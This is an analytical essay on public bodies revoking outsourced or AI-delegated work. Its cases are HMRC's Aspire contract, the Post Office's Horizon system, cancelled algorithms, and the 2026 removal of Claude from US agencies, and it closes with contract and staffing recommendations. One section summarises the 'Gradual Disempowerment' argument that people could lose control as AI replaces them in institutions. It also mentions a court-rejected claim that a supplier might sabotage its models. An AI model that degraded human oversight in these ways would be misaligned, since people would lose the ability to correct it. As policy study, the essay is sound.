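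The auditors expected the total to reach £10.4bn by the contract's end in June 2017, compared with the £4.1bn HMRC had assumed when it chose Capgemini. Most of the increase was for additional work. Merging the tax and customs systems cost £1.0bn, further projects and services £3.0bn, and a three-year extension £2.3bn.

Aspire kept the tax system running. HMRC collected about £500bn a year with few serious failures, and the time the average employee lost to computer faults fell from 2,736 minutes in 2007–08 to 387 in 2013–14. A bad handover could therefore do a lot of damage. But the auditors found that HMRC had depended too much on its suppliers' technical knowledge between 2004 and 2012, which limited its ability to manage the contract commercially.

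HMRC had also given up some of its means of leaving the contract. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) describes two renegotiations in which HMRC made concessions in return for savings. In 2007 it lost the right to withdraw services from the contract. In 2009 it gave the suppliers exclusivity, promised to spend a minimum amount, and suspended its option to compare their prices with the market until 2011. HMRC was under pressure to cut its costs each year, so it had a strong reason to accept immediate savings in return for a weaker position later.

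HMRC took years to recover some of this control. In January 2012 Capgemini agreed in principle to let HMRC manage Fujitsu and Accenture directly, so that HMRC could learn more about their work before replacing them. The change took effect in January 2015.

By then HMRC planned to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and bring up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff in-house. Capgemini accepted the 2017 exit in a non-binding agreement in December 2014. Two months later, another government department announced that it would extend its computing contract. Capgemini argued that the government had changed its policy on extensions, and demanded extensions of its own in return for releasing other services early. HMRC could not easily refuse, because it needed Capgemini's agreement to take over any services before 2017.

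Capgemini's bargaining was only part of the reason for the delay. In July 2015, ministers approved the first transfers but told HMRC to propose different options for the rest. HMRC had also promised the Treasury savings and extra tax revenue that depended on its computer systems running without interruption. In 2016, HMRC settled on a plan for the 18 services that Capgemini and Fujitsu provided. It would take eight in-house, buy replacements for five, and leave five with the same suppliers until 2020.

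HMRC estimated that this plan had a net present value of £233m to £374m, compared with £565m for the version with more insourcing. Most of the difference was the profit margins and overheads that HMRC would keep paying to suppliers. HMRC set aside up to £700m for the exit and expected to save about £200m a year by 2020–21. The auditors reported HMRC's forecasts without evaluating them.

HMRC also had difficulty finding people. Capgemini's employees knew old systems that few others understood, so they were hard to replace and attractive to other employers. HMRC set up a government company to employ them, partly so that it could offer pay packages closer to private-sector ones without setting a precedent for the civil service. The first 228 staff and contractors moved to the company in December 2015. Capgemini complained that negotiating the transfers in stages was unsettling its staff and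 causing some to leave, and used this to press for a single agreement on everything that remained.

HMRC assessed 1,061 of its own computing staff, about two-thirds of the total, and found that on average they were not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required.

The 2020 date also turned out to be too early. In March 2022 HMRC gave Capgemini a new £214.5m contract, without competition, to support a group of old tax applications. HMRC's *Core Business Platform Support and Maintenance Services* (2022) explains that HMRC believed only Capgemini knew enough to retire some of these applications safely, because it had supported them for 18 years. HMRC planned to modernise the others so that rival firms could eventually bid for the work.

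In July 2025 HMRC increased the contract's value by £107.3m, to £321.8m. The increase was 50% of the original value, the most allowed under the procurement rule HMRC relied on. In *Retained Core Business Services (CBP)* (2025), HMRC said it could not change supplier because of the applications' complexity. It had expected its use of the services to fall as it retired old applications.

Fujitsu also still runs three data centres for HMRC. In 2025 it received a new £220.3m contract to run them until 2028, according to PublicTechnology's *Government aims to quickly and securely remove Fujitsu across Whitehall* (2025). The government soon corrected the statement behind that headline, since it had no plan to remove Fujitsu beyond HMRC. HMRC's *Procurement for the provision of Hyperscaler Services to enable Data Centre Exit* (2025) sets June 2028 as the deadline for leaving the data centres, 11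 years after Aspire was supposed to end.

Amazon Web Services has won a ten-year contract worth nearly £500m to help with that move, Computer Weekly reports. HMRC will replace one supplier with another for this part of the work. The other parts of Aspire have had mixed results. HMRC took back responsibility for designing how its systems fit together and created an organisation that could run some of them. It also divided its five main technology contracts into 30 smaller ones under a programme that began in 2020, according to DatacenterDynamics, but Capgemini, Fujitsu and Accenture all won new work from HMRC in 2022.

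### Horizon: an in-house replacement that failed

The Post Office, which the British government owns, has used Fujitsu's Horizon system since 1999 to record sales and accounts in its branches. Errors in the software made it look as if money was missing, and nearly 1,000 of the subpostmasters who run branches were wrongly convicted. This gave the Post Office an unusually strong reason to leave Fujitsu.

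The Post Office first tried to replace Horizon with its own system, which would have been a revocation in the sense used here. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that the Post Office planned to finish this system, New Branch IT, by March 2024 at an initial cost of £200m. The Post Office's 2021 notice extending Fujitsu's contract to March 2024 described new terms that would give it access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property and require Fujitsu to help transfer the work.

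These exit terms could not help much without a working replacement. Development of the replacement fell behind, and Asian Trader reports that cost estimates rose to as much as £2bn. The Post Office then abandoned the project and decided to buy from outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. The Post Office seems to have underestimated how difficult it would be to build one system for banking, government services, post and retail sales.

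Meanwhile, the Post Office had to keep renewing Fujitsu's contract. The latest extension costs £41m and runs to 31 March 2027. The Post Office warns in *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) that it may need another 6 to 12 months, and the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* cites unnamed sources who say Fujitsu could stay until 2028. The contract's total value has grown from about £847m to £2.479bn.

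The Post Office said in the extension notice that Horizon used outdated programming languages, had a structure that was hard to change, and could not simply be handed to another supplier. But six months later it announced that Accenture would take over running the system. The main obstacle in 2025 was that a new supplier could not be ready by the following March.

Such notices are imperfect evidence of technical dependence. The Post Office and HMRC both extended contracts under a rule that requires them to show that changing supplier is not possible for economic or technical reasons. This gives a public body that simply started too late an incentive to emphasise how complicated its software is. The software is probably complex in both cases, but the notices do not show how much of the delay earlier preparation could have avoided.

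The Post Office announced two replacement contracts in May 2026. Accenture's £322.8m contract is to run Horizon during the changeover. The other, with the American retail software company OneView Commerce, is for a new branch system and lasts at least ten years. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* gives the price of the OneView contract as £169.2m. OneView Commerce (2026) announced in August that it had signed the contract, and gave the same price without VAT, £141m.

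OneView's product is standard software that other retailers also use, whereas Horizon was built for the Post Office. This should make it easier to find people who understand the new system, although the Post Office will still depend on OneView to maintain it. OneView plans to introduce it in phases, and the schedule was still being prepared in August.

| | Aspire | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First planned exit | June 2017 | March 2024 |
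| First cost estimate | £563m for the exit programme | £200m for an in-house system |
| Later cost estimate | Up to £700m | Up to £2bn before cancellation |
| Position in late 2026 | Capgemini supports old applications; Fujitsu's data centre contract runs to 2028 | Fujitsu's contract runs to March 2027 and may need another extension |
| Who takes over | HMRC's own staff for some services, other suppliers for the rest | Accenture and OneView |

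The cost estimates in the table cover different things, so they do not show which exit cost more. HMRC's figures include legal work, staff, buying back assets and an allowance for risks, while the Post Office's are for developing one system.

### Cancelled algorithms

HMRC and the Post Office had to keep the old system running until a new one was ready. Governments have dropped many smaller systems much faster, especially those that only advised officials or selected cases for them to examine.

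The broadest collection of such cases is *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* by Redden, Brand, Sander and colleagues (2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. They identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The systems' tasks included detecting welfare fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk. The researchers searched public documents and media reports for cases, and studied some in more detail.

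Agencies often gave up a system because they doubted that it worked. Other reasons included court cases, protests, critical media reports, political intervention, and concerns about privacy or discrimination. Several of these often occurred together. For example, a newspaper investigation might lead to a lawsuit, which might then make an agency look more carefully at whether the system was worth defending.

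*The Fall of an Algorithm* by Johnson, Moharana, Harrington and colleagues (2024) examines 40 cases, including some from private companies. It covers only systems that organisations abandoned because of actual or potential harm. Johnson and colleagues divide abandonment into six phases, which can repeat. Somebody discovers the system, diagnoses what is wrong with it and spreads the findings. Critics and the organisation then discuss the problem, and the organisation decides what to do and stops using the system.

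Both studies are more useful for understanding why organisations stop using a system than for estimating how hard it is to stop. Like the main database of remunicipalisation, they cannot show what share of attempts succeed. They also do not establish what share of the systems were still pilots or had human staff working alongside them, although either would probably make a large difference to how hard a system is to withdraw.

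Two cases show why. In 2019 the London borough of Hackney ended a trial of a system that predicted which families needed help, after it failed to produce the expected benefits. Social workers had kept assessing families themselves throughout the trial. In August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, suspended a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, after campaigners challenged it in court. Its officers were already making the final decisions, so they could carry on with a different sorting method.

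Australia's Robodebt scheme was much harder to undo, because finding and correcting its wrong decisions took much more work than switching off the calculation that produced them. The scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income across the whole year, and demanded repayment without the checks officials had previously made. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and in May 2020 it promised to refund A$721m on about 470,000 debts.

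### Loss of skill

Having staff who can resume a task is useful only if they can still do it well. Some evidence from medicine suggests that people may become worse at unassisted work soon after they begin to use AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the doctor used it.

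The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

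Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But patients were randomly assigned only after the AI arrived, so the random assignment does not rule out other causes for the difference between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including AI-assisted ones, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Tired doctors with less time for each patient might miss more adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

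The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors who used it in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. If the only change had been a loss of unassisted skill, doctors using AI should have found adenomas at least as often as doctors had earlier without it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might have lowered detection in both groups. Relying on the AI may also have made doctors less attentive even while they were using it.

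The study therefore suggests skill loss, but the evidence is fairly weak. A better test would follow the same doctors for longer while keeping their workload constant. If the effect is real, the speed at which it appeared is worrying, because these doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Letting staff do some cases unaided might then not be enough to preserve their skill.

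It is unclear how far this applies to government offices. Spotting a small growth on a moving image is a visual skill, while deciding a benefit claim depends more on knowing rules and judging documents. HMRC's 25% skills gap concerns office work, but HMRC measured it only once, after more than a decade of outsourcing, so its staff may never have had some of the missing skills.

### Removing Claude from the US government

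In 2026 the US government provided the most important test so far of withdrawing a modern AI model. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the department's final offer, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

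Agencies already using Claude had six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. They included the Commerce Department, which used it to write analytical reports, and Customs and Border Protection, which used it among other tools to summarise documents. The Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for programming.

Some civilian agencies acted almost immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff that it would disable Claude but keep their user histories. It had given all of them access only in December, so most had presumably worked without Claude a few months earlier. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, removed Anthropic from its testing platform and its main purchasing list. It also ended an agreement offering Claude for $1 per agency for a year, according to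 Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*.

The military had a harder task. In February, Claude was the only AI model in its classified systems, according to an Axios report summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Defense officials admitted that removing it would be complicated. Some of the dependence was indirect, because contractors such as Palantir had built Claude into their own products. A department can end its contract with a model's supplier and still have the model in software it buys from another company.

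The possible substitutes were all models from other companies. xAI had just agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems, but people who spoke to Axios doubted that it would be an equivalent replacement. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available in unclassified systems, and officials were discussing whether to extend them to classified ones. Anthropic offered to help make the transition smooth, unlike Capgemini, which tried to delay its departure from HMRC by demanding extensions.

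On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to companies with ties to hostile countries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered that Claude be removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising a later court opinion.

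Anthropic brought two lawsuits, with different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found no evidence for the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models. But she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

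Lin also pointed out that only days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, he had proposed using emergency powers to make the company supply its technology. The government also continued to discuss working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. It evidently still saw considerable value in a supplier it was trying to remove.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case. It upheld the department's decision, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. The California ruling against the wider restrictions remained in place. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court to reconsider or take the case to the Supreme Court.

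The department later told MeriTalk that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* dates the announcement to eight months after the designation, around the beginning of November and about two months after the deadline. The last system may have stopped using Claude earlier. The main evidence that the removal is complete is the department's own statement, because there is no independent audit comparable to the National Audit Office's work on Aspire.

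Even if the removal took the full eight months, it was much faster than HMRC's departure from Aspire. Several companies sell models that can do similar work to Claude, but nobody else sold a copy of HMRC's old tax applications. Agencies had also used Claude for a much shorter time than HMRC had used Aspire.

The military probably changed supplier instead of returning the work to people. Officials have not published a list of what replaced Claude in each system, but the alternatives they discussed in February all came from other AI companies. The civilian agencies may have varied more. Where Claude mainly helped employees write and summarise, some could go back to doing this themselves, while others could use another chatbot. Neither the order nor the court rulings required agencies to show that their staff could do the work without AI.

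## Which lessons apply to AI and which do not

When the US military dropped Claude and HMRC tried to leave Aspire, computers kept doing most of the work. A public body that wants people to make the decisions again has a different problem, and most of the evidence on it comes from public takeovers of water, rail and probation services. That evidence applies to AI only where the features that made those takeovers easy or hard are also present.

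### Comparing the two kinds of delegation

| Feature | Public services | Decisions delegated to AI | Revoking AI is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract end date | Often decades away | Often a year or a few years away | Easier |
| Ownership of assets | The city owns the network or has to buy it | The supplier owns the model | Easier, if people take over |
| Data and records | Often incomplete | Potentially a log of every decision | Easier, if the contract gives access |
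| Staff who can transfer | 45% in Paris, 89% in Lyon | None | Harder |
| Known way of doing the work | Changes slowly | Exists for older tasks, may be out of date | Harder over time |
| Rival suppliers | Often one or two | Several, but many products may share a model | No easier, since a rival is only a replacement |
| Neutral forum | Courts, auditors and voters | The same, but they may use AI too | Harder, if they rely on it |

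Compensation was Berlin's largest cost, but it is unlikely to be the main obstacle with AI. An agency can often buy AI by the year, and it has no use for the supplier's model if it gives the work back to people. But an agency can renew a yearly subscription many times without asking whether it could manage without the system, whereas a council has to decide what to do when a 25-year lease ends.

Records could also be more complete with AI than with contractors. Paris took over incomplete inventories of its water network, but an AI system can store every input and output. However, a new officer may learn from the log that the system rejected 3,000 claims but not which facts mattered.

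The agency can take back a small share of decisions at a time, which a city can't easily do with its water supply. It might send one claim in twenty to an officer, compare the results with the system's, and raise the share if the officers do well. Mixed delivery therefore suits benefit claims better than most utilities.

The biggest disadvantage of taking a task back from AI is that no staff transfer to the agency with it. An AI supplier employs engineers who understand the model, but they have never decided a benefit claim. The agency's own officers know how to do that, but the agency may have let them go when it bought the system. If so, it has to train new ones, using procedures that may predate several changes in the law. If AI has done the task from the start, there may be no older procedure, and the agency may have to choose between keeping the system and stopping the task.

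People may also do the work less well than the AI did. Suppose an agency decides 400,000 claims a year, and the AI gets 2% of them wrong while officers get 5% wrong. Revocation would then produce 12,000 more wrong decisions a year. Transition costs are temporary, but these extra errors would continue, so the agency needs a correspondingly strong reason to revoke. Such a reason might be that the AI's errors all fall on one group of claimants, or that the supplier refuses to let anyone examine them.

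The size of the gap depends on the task. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did only slightly better with AI than without it, but they used a system introduced in 2021. Newer models may be much further ahead of people in office work, or behind them where a decision depends on something that isn't in the file. An agency can measure the gap by testing its officers and the system on the same cases, but only while it still has competent officers to test.

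Moving the work to a system the agency controls also counts as revocation, and if the gap is large, it may be more realistic than returning the work to people. Some developers publish their models, so an agency can run its own copy, which the supplier can't withdraw. The agency would still need people to maintain the system and judge its results, and the Post Office's failed replacement for Horizon shows the risk of building too much in-house.

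### Training new officers from a small core

Retained staff matter more for AI than for water, because they are the only teachers the agency has. Imagine that the agency needs 400 trained officers to do the work without AI, and that each trained officer can train three recruits a year. The recruits can teach others the following year, so the number of officers quadruples annually. If *N₀* is the number retained, the number after *t* years is:

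***N(t) = N₀ × 4ᵗ***

| Retained officers | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years needed to reach 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | – | – | 1 |
| 40 | 160 | 640 | – | 2 |
| 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cannot start internally |

Cutting the core from 40 officers to 10 saves 30 salaries and adds a year to the time needed to bring the service back in-house. If the agency cuts the last 10 as well, it saves only 10 more salaries and has to find the first trainers for its new officers elsewhere, perhaps by bringing back retired officers or borrowing some from another country's service.

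The results depend heavily on how fast people learn. If each officer can train only one recruit a year, a core of 40 needs four years. Probation officers take up to 27 months to train, and two rounds of training that long would last four and a half years. If half of the 40 have lost too much skill to teach the work, the agency in effect starts with 20 and needs three years. Ordinary staff turnover matters much less. Even if about 9% of officers leave every year, as in probation, 40 officers grow to more than 500 in two years.

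The model leaves out several other problems:

- The agency has to find up to 360 suitable recruits and pay them while they learn.
- Officers who are teaching have less time to decide claims, so the AI has to keep running in the meantime. The supplier knows this and can charge accordingly, as Eau de Paris suspected its outgoing contractors had done.
- Newly trained officers may be poor teachers, especially for unusual cases.
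- The agency may need more than 400 officers by then. If cheap AI decisions have led it to review ten times as many claims as before, doing the same work by hand would take 4,000 officers, which a core of 40 would need four years to reach.

The last problem may be the most serious, because it can arise even if the agency keeps all its old staff. The agency could cut its reviews back to the old level, but by then the public might expect the new level.

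### When everyone depends on AI

The retraining example assumes that only one agency has lost its officers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if the same thing happened across the economy, culture and government. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to respond to them, and people could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing power.

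Several steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument bear on revocation. They argue that if people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to train them, so the skills may start to disappear before the AI is ready. The researchers call this anticipatory disinvestment. They also expect officials to ask AI what laws to pass and even what the law is, and reviewers to need AI to understand decisions made by other AI systems. They compare an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens' taxes and so gives them less leverage to change its course.

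*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version in the proceedings of a major machine-learning conference, presents an argument, not an experiment. The history of public services supports part of the argument. Paris let its expertise in water decline after it delegated the service, but later rebuilt it, as American local governments did with computing.

How far the lessons of these recoveries apply to AI depends on whether people elsewhere still have the skill. Paris had lost its water engineers, but Veolia, Suez and public operators elsewhere in France still employed thousands of people who knew how to run a network, and the city could hire some of them. If every benefits agency automates at the same time, and no private firm does similar work by hand, there may be nobody to hire. A public body that wants to revoke a delegation to AI should therefore check who still has the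 skill across the whole labour market, as well as among its own staff.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption it finds in this theory and similar ones, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, people would keep doing many tasks and would keep the skills to do them. But a government can become dependent even on a system that has stopped improving, as HMRC did with its old tax applications.

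*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people economically productive. It also praises the paper it criticizes for helping to show how competition contributes to two more familiar dangers, AI systems with the wrong goals and the concentration of power. If those are the main dangers, whether the government controls the system that decides claims may matter more than whether officials can still decide them by hand. That would be a reason to prefer a model the agency runs itself.

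Another objection is that states, markets and culture will correct each other's mistakes. Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that all three would come to rely less on people at the same time, so moving the problem from one to another only puts more strain on the one it moves to. The public-service cases support the objection up to a point. Auditors in Paris and, in Berlin's case, the federal cartel office helped hold the water companies to account, but they could do so because they did not depend on the companies they were examining.

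The auditors of an AI system might be less independent than a contractor's. Suppose a minister asks whether to keep the system that decides benefit claims, and an official uses an AI assistant to summarise 2,000 pages of evaluations. Even if the assistant isn't biased towards AI, it may leave out an important weakness, and an official who has never decided a claim may not notice. Using a different supplier's assistant helps, but not if both models make the same mistake.

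Paris had a milder version of this problem when the water distributors owned shares in SAGEP, the company that supervised them. François Leblanc, the former deputy director of Eau de Paris, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that supervisors trained by the firm they supervise cannot easily be independent. He also thought private operators deliberately kept things complicated to discourage change, and that this made politicians and officials hesitate. The complexity of AI may be genuine, but it could have the same effect.

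### What a public body would need

A delegation to AI should end on a fixed date unless somebody decides to renew it. The evidence for this is strong for utilities. Paris and Lyon avoided paying for lost profits by waiting for their leases to expire, while Berlin had to buy out its contractors. The evidence is weaker for AI because compensation is probably small. The better reason for an end date is that it gives the agency a regular occasion to check whether it could still do without the system.

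The contract also needs a reversibility clause. Lyon had a detailed one and Paris did not, and Lyon's handover was smoother. This is moderate evidence, because it comes from two cities that also differed in other ways. For AI, the clause should cover the instructions and settings the agency uses, its test results, and any model the supplier has trained on the agency's records.

The lesson about access to data and logs has better support, since Eau de Paris never recovered some of the information its contractors had held. The agency should therefore keep its own copy throughout the contract, as Lyon did. It also needs records of each decision to correct past mistakes, because without them it might not know whom to repay after a failure like Robodebt.

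Several cases show the value of retaining staff, including British rail, which had an operator of last resort, and HMRC, which lacked people who understood its own systems. These cases do not show how many staff are enough. The probation service kept thousands of staff and still struggled, partly because it did not know how long the work took. An agency therefore needs officers who still decide real cases, and it needs to measure regularly how many cases each officer can handle.

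Rehearsing a fallback has the weakest direct evidence. Hackney's social workers could easily carry on without its prediction system, but they had been doing the work all along, not rehearsing it. The colonoscopy study weakly suggests that doing some cases unaided may not preserve skill. Even so, a rehearsal would be fairly cheap. One office could handle all its claims without the system for a week every year, and would soon find out whether its forms were up to date and whether anyone had the authority to sign a decision.

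Finally, the agency needs to set aside money for the exit before it has to leave. Boulder nearly ran out of money before it learned the price of its electricity grid. But HMRC had a large reserve and still missed its deadlines, so money helps only if the agency also has the necessary people and software. The best time to create the reserve is when the delegation begins, because later the annual savings will already be part of somebody's budget.

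### What current rules provide

Rules in Europe and the United States already cover parts of this list. They mostly make it easier to change suppliers.

| Requirement | EU Data Act | EU model clauses | US memorandum M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | No fixed date, but exit at up to two months' notice | Left to the main contract | Criteria for ending use, where practicable |
| Reversibility | Help and continuity during a switch | Technical documentation | Knowledge transfer and portability |
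| Data and logs | Input and output data, without trade secrets | Logs at the end, data sets on request | Planned transfer of data and derived products |
| Retained staff | None | None | None |
| Rehearsed fallback | None | Stop button and human override only | None |
| Funding | Phases out switching charges | Usually no extra fee for the supplier's duties | None |

The EU Data Act applies to data processing services, chiefly cloud computing, and probably covers many AI systems that run on a supplier's computers. Article 25, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its website, lets a customer move to another provider or to its own computers. The notice period can't exceed two months, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. A provider that can show this is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months. An agency that wanted to leave as soon as possible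 would therefore normally be out within about three months, and within nine at most.

That is much faster than an agency could train 400 officers. But the customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate, and the provider must keep the service running during that time. This could give an agency the two years it needs in the retraining example. It is uncertain whether an agency could use the extension to return work to people, since the Act is meant for moves between computer systems. The agency would probably have to transfer its data to its own computers as part of the change.

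The EU Data Act lets customers export the data they put in and the results they get out, but not the supplier's know-how. Customers cannot export assets protected by intellectual property or trade secrets, which would normally include the model. According to RPC's *The EU Data Act is live*, the Act has applied since 12 September 2025, and from 2027 providers will no longer be able to charge for switching.

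Some of these rights may become narrower. The European Commission's *Digital package* proposes exemptions for smaller providers and for custom-made services, which governments often commission. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that the new exemptions would cover only contracts concluded by 12 September 2025, and that fully bespoke services already have an exemption. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, Council of the EU, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, which it had to do before negotiations could begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

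The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are closer to what a reversibility clause for AI would need. The supplier has to keep the system's logs and hand them over when the contract ends. The public body owns the data it supplies, including versions the supplier has cleaned or labelled, and can demand it at any time in a common format. By default it can also demand the other data sets used to develop the system, and it can audit the supplier once a year. The public body might therefore be able to have another firm train a similar model, but the supplier doesn't have to hand over the one it built.

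Many of the stronger clauses are optional, such as live access to the logs and the right to let another firm use the supplier's data sets to develop the system further. The clauses are a working document, and no public body has to use them. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* adds a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

The main American rules on buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22 to federal agencies, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender or extend from about the end of September 2025. These contracts must protect the agency against dependence on one supplier, for example by giving it rights to the code and models that the supplier produces under the contract. These rights would not normally cover a general-purpose model that the supplier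 already had.

Vought also wants agencies to favour suppliers that do not demand minimum spending or exclusivity, both of which HMRC had granted under Aspire. When agencies test a system independently, they should use data the supplier has not seen, which would help to ensure that the agency, not the supplier, judges the system.

But the memorandum excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies, so it doesn't cover the classified military systems, where officials expected Claude to be hard to remove. It also excludes common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, so an agency could come to depend on AI through ordinary office software.

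A proposed EU law deals with a different risk, that the supplier might end the relationship. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, warned that critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off". According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and to create common standards for "sovereign" cloud services. This would give governments more European suppliers to choose from, but it would not increase the number of trained officers they have.

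### Is it wasteful to keep people in reserve?

One objection to retaining staff is that the agency pays people to do work that a machine does more cheaply and perhaps better. At €60,000 each, the 40 retained officers would cost €2.4m a year, which the agency could spend on paying more benefits or correcting more errors. If AI keeps improving, the agency may never want to return to human decisions, and the money spent on the officers would then have been wasted.

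Firefighters are also idle much of the time, so the reserve should be judged by how likely the agency is to need it and how much a delay would cost. Suppose that taking the work back would take two years with the 40 officers and four without them, because the agency would need a year to find ten experienced people elsewhere and another three to train the rest. If each year of delay costs €50m in wrong decisions and higher supplier prices, the reserve saves €100m whenever the agency has to revoke. It is worth €2.4m a year if the chance of needing it is above 2.4% a year. For a system that summarises documents, the cost of delay may be close to zero, and the agency would be right not to keep a reserve.

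The officers don't have to be idle either. In the example, 400 officers can decide 400,000 claims a year, so 40 could handle a tenth of them. They would keep their skills and give the agency an independent check on the AI. Some claimants might get worse decisions as a result, but the agency can reduce this risk by having an officer decide first without seeing the AI's answer, then investigating the cases where the two disagree. The supplier would also know that the agency had an alternative, which could lead it to charge less.

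The reserve of officers may be harder to protect than to justify. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Most public agencies have no competitor that could put them out of business, so they face less of this pressure than companies do. But they must find savings every year. HMRC weakened its own exit rights to do so, and a reserve that nobody had used for ten years would be easy to cut.

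Sharing the reserve would reduce the cost. Leblanc suggested a joint organisation for water authorities that would keep technical knowledge and train staff, although he said early attempts had run into legal, governance and funding problems. Ten benefits agencies could similarly share a core of 40 officers. This works if only one agency at a time has to leave its supplier. If all ten use the same model and it fails, they will need the same 40 people at once and will have to train 4,000 officers between them instead of 400.
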